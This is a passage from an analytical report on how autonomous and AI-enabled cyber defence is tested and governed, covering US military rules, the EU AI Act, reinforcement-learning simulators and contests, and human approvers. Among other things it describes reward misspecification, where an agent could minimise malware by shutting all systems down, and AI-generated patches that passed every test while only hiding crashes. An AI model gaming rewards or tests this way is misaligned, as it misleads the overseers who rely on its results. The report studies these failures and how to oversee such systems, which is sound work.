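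### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The department does not appear to have lifted the exclusion.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which sequence of choices leads to a goal. The method suits changing situations with an opponent, so it is a natural choice for autonomous cyber defence. The exclusion therefore covers some of the systems for which removing human approval is most tempting. It also covers the large language models that a security operations centre might use to summarise logs. The department's general rules on operational testing still apply to these systems, but they were not written to address these systems' particular weaknesses.

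The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test equipment during development, has a similar gap. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

Deployment is proceeding before these procedures are complete. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to help commanders with battle management and targeting, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Such agents usually run on language models. If these do, the most specific operational test procedure for military AI does not apply to them.

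### Guidebooks and assurance cases

According to the February 2025 guidebook, testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. Small changes in the input can alter the output, the models have too many parameters to explore, their behaviour depends on the training data in complicated ways, and developers change them often. This makes it hard to generalise from a particular test to a buyer's decision. The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early and use mathematical proofs alongside physical tests.

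In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense warns that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designers, developers and testers. A driver can correct for a truck that pulls to the left, but an autonomous truck can do so only if its designers anticipated the problem. Testing therefore has to cover situations that people used to handle as they arose.

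The guidebook recommends combining real equipment with simulated equipment and surroundings. Testers begin mostly in simulation and add real components as the system matures, which lets them try dangerous situations cheaply. The results depend on how closely the simulation matches reality. The guidebook also recommends keeping safety-critical code separate from other code, so that a change to a map display, for example, does not require a new test of the flight controls. This makes frequent updates easier only if the separation works and the learned component is outside the safety-critical code.

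Engineers can combine such evidence in an assurance case. They begin with a claim about the whole system and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test or prove. They explain why the evidence supports each small claim, and why the small claims together support the large one. They also record "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail, and try to answer them.

Suppose the water plant wants to let its security program isolate office computers without approval. The main claim is that this would be acceptably safe. Part of the assurance case might look like this:

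| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The program rarely isolates healthy computers | A year of decisions in shadow mode | Engineers have retrained the program since |
| An intruder cannot easily provoke false isolations | Attacks by testers who know how the program works | The testers tried only a few methods |
| It never isolates more than two computers an hour | A proof about the runtime monitor | Someone can isolate computers through another tool |
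| Staff can reconnect a computer within ten minutes | Regular drills | The drills took place only in working hours |

No single test could establish the main claim. The plant can learn little about intruders from the shadow-mode record and nothing about how often the program is wrong from the proof. The table helps a reviewer see what each piece of evidence contributes and which pieces the plant must renew after an update.

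The structure cannot ensure that the engineers thought of everything, so a reviewer has to notice missing claims. For example, the table has no claim that the program detects real attacks, so a program that never isolated anything would satisfy every claim in it.

The department acknowledges that combining the confidence in separate claims is also difficult. If the plant is 95% confident in each of the four claims and needs all of them to be true, its confidence in the whole could be as low as 80%. The calculation is simple, but a figure such as 95% for the drills would be mostly a matter of judgement. Large assurance cases are also expensive to write and maintain.

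The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of its own military policy, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The policy sets requirements for governance, ethics, safety and testing over the life of an AI system, and assigns responsibility to named senior officers. This makes it clear who must answer for a failure, but the officer still needs evidence to decide whether a system is acceptable.

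Britain and the United States were also among the 58 states that had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by the time of the September 2025 guidebook. The declaration calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Russia, China and India had not endorsed it.

### Voluntary guidance for infrastructure

The clearest official warning against language models is in the December 2025 joint guidance on operational technology. CISA and its partner agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings because they can produce plausible but false information. The guidance uses "safety" only for physical safety, so a language model should not decide whether to open a relief valve but could perhaps decide whether to block a suspicious email. Isolating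 a control server is a borderline case because it is a security decision that can stop a physical process.

The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, citing safety and the strict timing that industrial control requires. A person can't approve each command to a valve that a controller adjusts ten times a second, so for fast processes this advice amounts to keeping AI out of direct control. For slow processes, such as filling a tank, an engineer could approve each change.

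AI-enabled processes also need a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies want operators to set the thresholds for this switch in advance. Manual fallbacks need earlier thresholds. The monitor on the plant's storage tank could hand over control when the water reached 4.6 metres because the valve closed automatically. If an engineer first had to make the 20-minute drive to the tank, the handover would have to begin at 2.6 metres.

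Manual operation also requires staff who still know how to do it. The guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need if it failed, and recommends training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. A manual fallback in the plant's procedures is weak evidence of safety if nobody has practised it for five years.

The agencies recommend testing the AI first on equipment built for tests, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. Operators should know how often to expect false alarms and missed events, and how the number of false alarms compares with the number of true ones. That comparison would show operators the base-rate problem before they let a detector act by itself.

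According to the guidance, human involvement adds context, catches errors, keeps operators in practice and builds trust in the system. These benefits are plausible, but the agencies give no figures for them. Trust is also a doubtful benefit unless the system is trustworthy.

A disclaimer in the document states that following its advice is voluntary. Operators who choose to follow it may still have trouble finding a suitable standard to test against, because current technical standards for AI mostly concern ordinary IT.

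### What Directive 3000.09 means by human judgement

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate".

The directive's other definitions show that it does not require human approval of each attack. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive sets conditions for developing both. The judgement about using force can therefore come before activation. For example, an officer who sends out a drone to attack any enemy radar in a certain area during the next hour has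 judged where, when and against what to use force, but will not confirm each strike.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before it enters service. The Department of Defense lists the tests that the reviewers expect to see, including realistic operational tests, repeated cyber tests and an analysis of unexpected behaviour. After a change to the system, testers must check that critical safety features still work and test any new operating state separately.

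Developers must also show that they can quickly reprogram the system's algorithms on new data. This helps them respond to drift and new enemy tactics, but every change makes the earlier tests less relevant. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that the system will avoid unintended attacks, and reviewers decide how much is sufficient.

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms, among others. It also exempts certain weapons from the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised defences that protect ships or bases by shooting down incoming missiles. The operator of such a defence may have only seconds to use a veto. These defences seem to be exempt because the threat is urgent and the targets are objects, not people.

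Because this directive exempts cyberspace, it does not require the senior reviews or a commander's "appropriate" judgement for a program that disconnects computers on a military network. The September 2025 guidebook recommends applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems, but it covers only those that act physically in the world.

### The changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days and standardised test methods within 120 days. Officials will review the test methods and then publish them "where appropriate", so some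 may never become public.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. NIST's definition also includes a given time. Without a specified time, a program that runs for a day without failing and one that runs for a year could both qualify as reliable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. An engineer who reconnects a wrongly isolated server is taking corrective action, so a system could be controllable in this sense even if nobody had approved or vetoed what it did.

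The text does not mention human judgement. It emphasises the chain of command and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties and privacy. Its only reference to human oversight criticises America's competitors for neglecting it.

Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which the armed forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule could help keep test results valid, because an unannounced update would replace the version that testers examined. It also stops a supplier from disabling a system without approval, even if the supplier has found a dangerous fault.

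A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of rapidly updating the directive. He asked how the department would protect American and allied forces if a revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that a more basic problem is disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. A looser definition could remove a weapon from the reviews without changing how it works.

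The armed forces had already revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it. According to NDTV, it describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would replace human approval with something like a human veto, or perhaps something closer to unattended operation, since a person monitoring a system may not have the time or authority to stop it. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

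The reported passages give speed as a reason for the change but do not state how reliable a system must be before it may initiate an attack. They also warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and hold commanders responsible for following the law of war. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That response describes current practice, so it does not contradict the doctrine's new chapter, which is about the future.

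The Pentagon and at least one supplier disagree about how reliable current systems are. Anthropic, whose models the armed forces use on classified networks, fell out with the department partly because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The company also wants humans to make the final decision to use force. Better test results could answer the reliability objection, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should always decide.

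### The Senate committee's proposals

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them as largely an endorsement of the Pentagon's plans, with more detailed conditions. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements meant to define it. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. They must also receive enough data to monitor it, and the system must keep records of how it selected its targets.

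The draft would also write the directive's reviews into law. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". This is stricter than the test manual's list of attacks, because testing against a fixed set would not be enough. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, even though testing against skilled opponents who change their methods takes more time and staff than replaying old attacks.

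A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could eventually supply scarce field evidence, as long as it also records how often each system was used. Otherwise, ten failures in 100 missions would look the same as ten in 100,000. The draft also bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is the clearest example of a rule that requires a human decision regardless of test results.

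Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act containing these proposals, and that its future was uncertain after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Both parties had accepted the AI provisions in committee, so the main threat to them may be the dispute over the rest of the bill.

The organisation of testing may also change. On 30 September, the Secretary of Defense ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command, with a target date of October 2027, and a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* compares this plan with a similar command in the Senate draft, which would have its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work closely with users can learn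 more about how people use a system, but a command that exists to field autonomous weapons may find it hard to report that one is not ready.

A less prominent rule already requires both test evidence and human approval. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and put it through reviews and security tests similar to those for human-written code. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for safety or security. Unlike an engineer facing ransomware, this reviewer can consult test results and usually has hours or days to decide.

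### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is a binding law for civilian systems. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure and road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk systems while they are in use, and Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

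Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

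Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, where relevant, protect the system against poisoning and inputs designed to mislead it. The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level. A supplier could report high accuracy on data from the training years, and the plant would learn how quickly accuracy falls on newer data only after it began using the system.

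These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check which date applies to their systems.

The act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Under one of its recitals, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A learned model that watches for dangerous water pressure would probably be high-risk, while the program that isolates the control server probably would not be, even though its mistakes could also stop the plant.

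### Where the documents require evidence

The table compares what each document asks for and whom it binds.

| Document | Evidence | Person | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Withheld data, whole-system tests, attacks, tests of users | No rule on approval | Binding on US military programmes, but excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI |
| 2025 guidebooks | Methods for testing, proofs and assurance cases | No rule on approval | Advice |
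| Directive 3000.09 | Tests, new tests after changes, two senior reviews | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Binding, but excludes cyberspace capabilities |
| 2026 memorandum | Orders standard test methods | Chain of command | Binding on US agencies |
| April 2026 doctrine | None in the reported passages | Monitoring, with commanders responsible | Military doctrine |
| Senate draft | Realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, incident records | Supervision and the ability to intervene | Not law in mid-November 2026 |
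| Joint OT guidance | Staged tests, known error rates | Human in the loop for most active control | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Stated accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Effective oversight | Binding once its duties apply, but excludes military use |

The targeting doctrine comes closest to requiring only human approval. The manual, by contrast, requires detailed evidence but has no rule on who must approve an action. None of the documents sets a numerical failure rate or specifies how many of the machine's errors a human supervisor must catch. The manual's tests of users could measure how many errors they catch if testers planted some, but the manual does not require testers to do so.

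Of the documents in the table, probably only the voluntary guidance applies to the water plant's security program. The military rules do not apply to a civilian plant, and the EU's high-risk rules probably do not cover a program used only for cybersecurity. If the same program protected the water supply of an American military base, the test manual could apply, but only if the program had learned from labelled examples. The manual does not cover programs that learn by trial and error, although their behaviour is probably harder to predict.

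## Simulations and contests of automated cyber defence

A runtime monitor can limit what a cyber defence program does, but it cannot show whether the program chooses well within those limits. Engineers have to watch the program respond to many attacks to find that out, and no operator would allow that many attacks on a working network. Nearly all the evidence about these programs therefore comes from simulated networks, a few test networks of real software, and contests.

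### Learning to defend by trial and error

Most research on autonomous cyber defence uses reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent (the program being trained) receives an observation of the network and chooses an action. The simulator computes the result and returns a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights to make actions followed by a high total reward more likely.

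CAGE 2, a widely used simulated network, has 13 computers in three groups: office machines, business servers and the operational machines that the attacker wants to reach. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a defending agent that observes 52 bits, four for each computer, which record signs of scanning or compromise. The agent has 145 possible actions, most of which apply one of a few measures to a chosen computer. It can analyse a machine, remove malicious processes, set up a decoy, or restore the machine from a clean copy, which takes the machine out of service for a while.

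Bates and colleagues trained each agent for 2.5 million steps in a version of this simulator. At one action every 30 seconds, the same training would take more than two years on real machines. The agent would also spend much of that time making mistakes, because it learns which actions are harmful by trying them.

### How a reward can teach the wrong lesson

The reward is the agent's only measure of success. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) use a simple reward in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They rate each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At every step, each compromised machine adds C + I to the penalty, each machine the agent has shut down adds A, and each machine it has isolated adds A/2. The agent learns to keep the total penalty low.

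Suppose the engineers at the water plant rate the control server C = 3, I = 5 and A = 5. A compromised server then loses 8 points a minute and an isolated one loses 2.5. If an alarm has probability p of being real, and isolation would stop the attack in time, leaving the server connected loses 8p points a minute on average. The agent does best to isolate the server when 8p is more than 2.5, or p is above 31%. The table shows what happens if the engineers rate availability lower.

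| Availability rating | Cost of isolation per minute | Agent isolates when the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

With a rating of 1, the agent would isolate the server after an alarm with a 10% chance of being real, and nine out of ten such isolations would stop a healthy plant. With a rating of 0, it would isolate the server at the slightest suspicion. Lohn and colleagues point out in their 2023 roadmap that an agent told only to keep malware off all systems could succeed by turning them all off. Conversely, if the engineers rated confidentiality and integrity at 1 each, a compromise would count as less harmful than isolation, and the agent would leave the server connected even when it was certain of an attack.

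Designers often add many detailed penalties to guide the agent, but each one sets the relative value of different kinds of outcomes. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that a reward may, for example, treat restoring a user's computer as equivalent to restoring an operational server.

Bates and colleagues compared detailed rewards with simple ones in two simulators, with 25 training runs for each combination. In Yawning Titan, a simulator from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the best reward gave one point when no machine was compromised and subtracted one when all were. Agents trained with it averaged 2.0 compromised machines, compared with 6.2 under a detailed reward. A reward that only penalised the loss of every machine did worst, at 10.3. As an agent improves, it meets that penalty less often, so it has little left to learn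 from.

In CAGE 2 the advantage was smaller. A simple reward reduced the average number of compromised machines from 1.41 to 1.29, but in the worst 5% of cases the number was 3.1, compared with 2.0 under the standard reward. With the simple reward, attackers gained high privileges on business servers far less often (1.3 times per episode instead of 21.8) but disrupted the operational server more often (0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03). Bates and colleagues consider the simple reward better aligned with security, but a water plant's operators might well prefer the standard reward because it better protects the operational server.

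### The CAGE challenges

The CAGE challenges are public contests, first announced in August 2021, in which researchers submit defenders for a simulated network. The simulator, CybORG, comes from Australia's defence research agency. The first two challenges used a small office network and the third a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023).

The attackers follow scripts that contestants can study. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the winners of the first challenge trained a separate policy against each of two attackers, and a third policy to choose between them. This is a sensible way to win, but it provides little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who behaves like neither.

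The scores are averages, which can hide rare disasters. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a winning defender lost an average of 8.1 points over 100 steps against the more direct attacker. A defender loses 10 points for each step that the operational server is compromised, so the server was usually safe. But if the server were compromised for 20 steps in one episode out of 50, the average loss would rise by only 4 points.

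CAGE 4 is larger, with five agents that each defend part of a network with a headquarters and two deployed sites. Simulated users try to work on the network and occasionally fall for phishing emails. Defenders lose points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations, so a perfect score is zero. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested the two defenders with public code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and closely reproduced their published scores, at about −191 and −131 over 500 steps.

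They then changed the attacker's priorities without giving it any new techniques. Once it fully controls a machine, the standard attacker spends half its turns exploring further, while the modified one spends nearly all of them causing damage. KEEP's score fell to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's to −843, about six times their usual losses. H-MARL Expert was still the better defender, so the contest had ranked the two correctly, but its scores would have greatly understated the harm from a more destructive intruder.

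Rice and colleagues also found a penalty that the contest's published reward tables omit. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even when it discards the order because the defending agent is still busy. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and 40 of the 51 points that separate the two defenders. When Rice and colleagues let a simple scripted rule overrule KEEP, 65% of the rule's restorations were correct by KEEP's own criterion, compared with 46% of KEEP's, and the rule recovered more machines. The score still fell by 333 points, almost entirely because of the penalty. When they held each order until the agent was free, the result was not clearly different from that of KEEP alone. A researcher using the simulator to study human supervisors could therefore have concluded that the supervisors' interventions did harm, when the problem was how the simulator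 handled their orders.

Small differences between scores are weak evidence that one policy is better than another. The top two entries on the leaderboard were less than 5 points apart, while two tests of the same policy on the same 100 episodes differed by up to 15 points. Retraining KEEP from scratch three times gave final scores that ranged from −190 to −317.

### From simulated networks to working machines

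The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which Dstl funded from March 2022 to March 2025, tried to bring such agents closer to military use. It supported Bates and colleagues' work on rewards. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports what the firm calls a world-first demonstration in a representative military industrial control system. Researchers also had military users evaluate prototypes with different degrees of autonomy to explore how autonomy affects trust and willingness to adopt the technology.

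Frazer-Nash led this part of the programme, and its account gives no attack types, success rates or results from the users. The demonstration suggests that engineers can connect a learned defender to this kind of equipment, but it does not show how often the defender makes the right choice. The firm describes the outcome as evidence of feasibility and a list of key challenges for operational use.

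Other researchers have measured how well policies trained in a simulator perform outside it, usually in an emulated network, which runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success rates were as low as 66% after such a move, and proposes training defenders in the emulated network from the start. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) examines a similar problem in attacking agents. Some kept their full performance on a closely related platform, but in a harder case the win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%.

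Nyberg and colleagues' test is the most informative because it included ordinary users and human defenders. They trained agents in simulation, then ran them in 134 two-hour episodes on a 37-machine network at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker tried to take over machines, while simulated staff sent emails, opened files and logged in remotely. The defenders could shut down a machine or cut its connections to other parts of the network.

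Nyberg and colleagues compared two learned agents with a fixed rule that acted on every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people experienced in analysing logs. The table shows the average costs with simulated staff present, on the same scale as the worked example. The exploring attacker roamed widely, while the targeted attacker took a short route to the payroll server.

| Defender | Harm by exploring attacker | Disruption by defender | Total, exploring attacker | Total, targeted attacker |
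|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned, no false alarms in training | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned, some false alarms in training | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The first learned agent held the exploring attacker back as well as the people did, but caused almost 12 times as much disruption. Most of the difference came from false alarms. The normal work of simulated staff roughly doubled the rate of false alarms, and with staff present, the three automated defenders' penalties against the targeted attacker rose by 80% to 109%. Training with a 1% rate of random errors helped a good deal, but the actual rate with staff present was 3.3%.

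Doing nothing against the targeted attacker led to less overall harm than any automated defence and about as much as human defence. This attacker compromised few valuable machines, so almost any disruption caused by the defence did more harm than it prevented.

Five people are a small sample, and only two of them faced the exploring attacker. The pace also suited them, because the attacker needed about two hours to reach its goals. The experiment shows that people can be more selective than current agents when they have time, but it doesn't show how they would cope with a five-minute attack. Nyberg and colleagues see potential in learned agents, but consider their own agent far from practical for a real organisation because it is sensitive to false alerts.

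### Defenders built on language models

A language model needs no training in a simulator and can explain its choices in words, which might help an engineer who has to approve them. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, put language models in charge of the defence in CAGE 4. A team of agents all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored an average of −2,547 against a range of attackers, compared with −493 for a team trained by reinforcement learning. The language models took 78 minutes for runs that the trained agents finished in 45 seconds.

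The comparison is unfair to the language models in that Castro and colleagues did not tell them how the simulator awards points. They withheld this to see how the models would reason about a realistic network. The models avoided restoring machines, possibly because their instructions warned that this disrupts users. Against one attacker, the team scored worse than no defence. Each setting had only two episodes. The models are also old now, so the size of the gap is out of date.

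Some of the models' explanations also changed the meaning of an action or misidentified the agent that had sent a warning, which could mislead an approver.

More recent designs use language models to write firewall rules from alerts, or combine language models with reinforcement learning. According to *COHORT* (2026), defensive agents still mostly operate in abstract simulators or follow reactive playbooks. Better models will probably make fewer reading errors, but they will need the same tests with false alarms and ordinary users before anyone can compare them with people.

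### What the simulations leave out

Most simulators make the attacker and defender take turns in a fixed order, which real attackers do not do. When Bates and colleagues randomised the order, so that the attacker could sometimes act twice in a row, every type of agent did much worse. Under the best reward, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 or less to 4.5. A real intruder could also study the defender beforehand, and could probably imitate the harmless office work that made agents in the Swedish network cut off machines.

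Simple cost functions also don't account for how services depend on one another. The one in the worked example adds up a separate cost for each machine. If the water plant needs only one of its two control servers, isolating the first has almost no effect and isolating the second as well stops the pumps, but the formula assigns the same cost to each. CAGE 4 handles this better because it bases penalties on the work that users lose, although its users and services are simulated too.

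People choose how heavily a simulation penalises a wrong action. With simulated staff present, the best learned agent in the Swedish test would do better than doing nothing only if harm from the targeted attacker counted about 3.4 times as much. An operator who considers a stolen payroll file very harmful might accept that weighting, while one who has to keep the water running might not. The scoring also leaves out later effects, such as staff switching the program off after repeated false alarms.

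### What has changed since the 2023 roadmap

The roadmap by Lohn and colleagues came from two British and American research centres, CETaS and CSET. It drew on 23 interviews and a review of the literature. Lohn and colleagues described a young field: the winning agent in CAGE 2 chose among only 36 actions, and its neural networks had about 21,000 parameters, compared with 8.2 million in the program that mastered the board game Go. They listed six requirements for a trustworthy system:

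- It adapts to new threats.
- It keeps records that people can audit.
- Operators can redirect or stop it.
- Operators can see what it is doing.
- It resists theft and tampering.
- It works in networks that differ from the one it trained in.

Some of the gaps have narrowed. The roadmap called for more and better simulators, and Hicks (2025) counted at least 32 in *Less is more?*. In 2023, it was unclear how to add or remove a computer without retraining the agent. The agents in the Swedish test could handle such changes, and randomly removing machines made no significant difference to their results, though only three of the 37 machines could be removed.

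Moving from simulation to a real network is still the main obstacle. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that used reinforcement learning to choose its responses. They add that playbooks already isolate or reinstall machines without a person involved when they detect a known attack pattern. These playbooks follow fixed rules that engineers can read, rather than learning which response to choose.

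### Two contests without human help

The roadmap also recommended contests with prize money. DARPA had held one in 2016, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines attacked each other's software and repaired their own. The programs were simplified and ran on an operating system made for the contest. Competitors mainly used fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied inputs to find ones that crash it, and symbolic execution, which calculates the input needed to reach a given part of the code. Lohn and colleagues note that competitors used almost no machine learning and that people had prescribed most of the techniques.

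The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave the teams access to language models. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's records in *SoK*. The teams' systems searched for about 143 hours for flaws that the organisers had planted, and no team member could intervene. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw and more for a patch that fixed it.

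DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. DARPA's text gives 68% as the share of found flaws that were patched, and Ghanem repeats this, but DARPA corrected this at the end of its page to 68% of all 63. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in the real software and supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unknown flaws, of which the systems had patched 12.

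DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost at about $152 per task. It counts any successful submission as a task, including an input that triggers a flaw or a correct judgement of a bug report, so this is not the cost per repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, although the money also paid for all their other work.

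Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the systems' scores to stability. Three of the seven systems largely stopped scoring partway through, two of them probably because one large project filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. A technician could have cleared a full disk in minutes, but the rules did not allow it. Plain fuzzing could find 34 of the planted flaws under laboratory conditions, and a system that had applied such basic techniques reliably throughout would have come in the top three.

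Some patches also passed every automatic test but were still wrong. When experts reviewed the passing patches by hand, they found mistakes in 38% and 46% of those from two simpler AI tools, and in 16% and 21% of those from the two highest-scoring systems in the contest. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after an arbitrary number of iterations. One introduced a memory leak, and another made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

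The contest penalised errors lightly. A team with half its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its points, and the third-place system had a patch accuracy of 32%. Volunteers who maintain open-source software would probably stop reading patches from a source that was wrong two times out of three.

DARPA and its partner agency set aside another $1.4 million to bring the tools into software that infrastructure depends on. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reports that teams receive this money only if they show they have deployed their technology in such projects. There appears to be no public tally of the flaws fixed this way. Zhang and colleagues describe several barriers. For example, the systems were built for large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per project, while many maintainers need something cheap that runs on one machine. The contest also provides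 little evidence about industrial controllers. FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices and probably the contest project closest to a plant's equipment, was not scored because the organisers had not supplied the test programs that fuzzing needs.

### Why a patch is easier to trust than a containment

If an AI system reports a flaw in a water plant's control software, it can supply an input that crashes the program. Engineers can check the report by running that input on a spare copy of the software. They can then apply the patch to the copy, confirm that the crash no longer occurs, and run the copy on a week of recorded pump data. They can install the new version on a quiet night, keeping the old one ready to restore. These tests give the person who approves the patch evidence that does not depend on the AI system's explanation.

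The engineers have none of this when an alarm goes off for ransomware on the same server. They cannot replay the attack to compare isolating the server with waiting, because the intruder may already be moving to the next machine. Isolating the server by mistake also stops the plant immediately, unlike a bad patch, which can fail on the spare copy without harming anyone.

Evidence also accumulates faster for patches than for responses to intrusions. Engineers can test hundreds of patches against known flaws and count the mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues did to calculate their error rates. A plant may face only a few real intrusions a year, and its operators never learn what would have happened if they had responded differently.

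Testing a patch takes time, though, and the system remains vulnerable in the meantime. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, engineers must choose between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting, much as they do when containing an attack. The incorrect patches in the contest also show that a test can catch only the mistakes it was designed to detect. Tests of a patch to software that controls pumps should therefore check that the pumps still work correctly, as well as that the crash no longer occurs.

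Drills make containment somewhat more like patching. During planned maintenance, engineers can isolate a system, measure the disruption and give the agent that figure instead of a guess on a scale from 1 to 5. However, drills don't help them determine whether the next alarm is real.

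## Experiments and interviews with the people who approve machine decisions

In the Swedish test, people defended the network more selectively than any program did. But they investigated the alerts themselves and chose their own responses, whereas an approver judges a machine's proposal, often in the middle of other work. To measure how well approvers do this, researchers plant known errors among the proposals and count how many are rejected. In recent experiments, approvers rejected from about one in seven to three in five of the planted errors.

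### Why approvers miss errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the errors that automation bias can cause into errors of commission and errors of omission. An engineer at the water plant makes an error of commission by approving the isolation of a healthy server because the program proposed it, and an error of omission by ignoring odd behaviour on an infected server because the program raised no alarm.

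People become complacent and check a machine less when it has usually been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a machine can therefore make the people who approve its decisions less careful.

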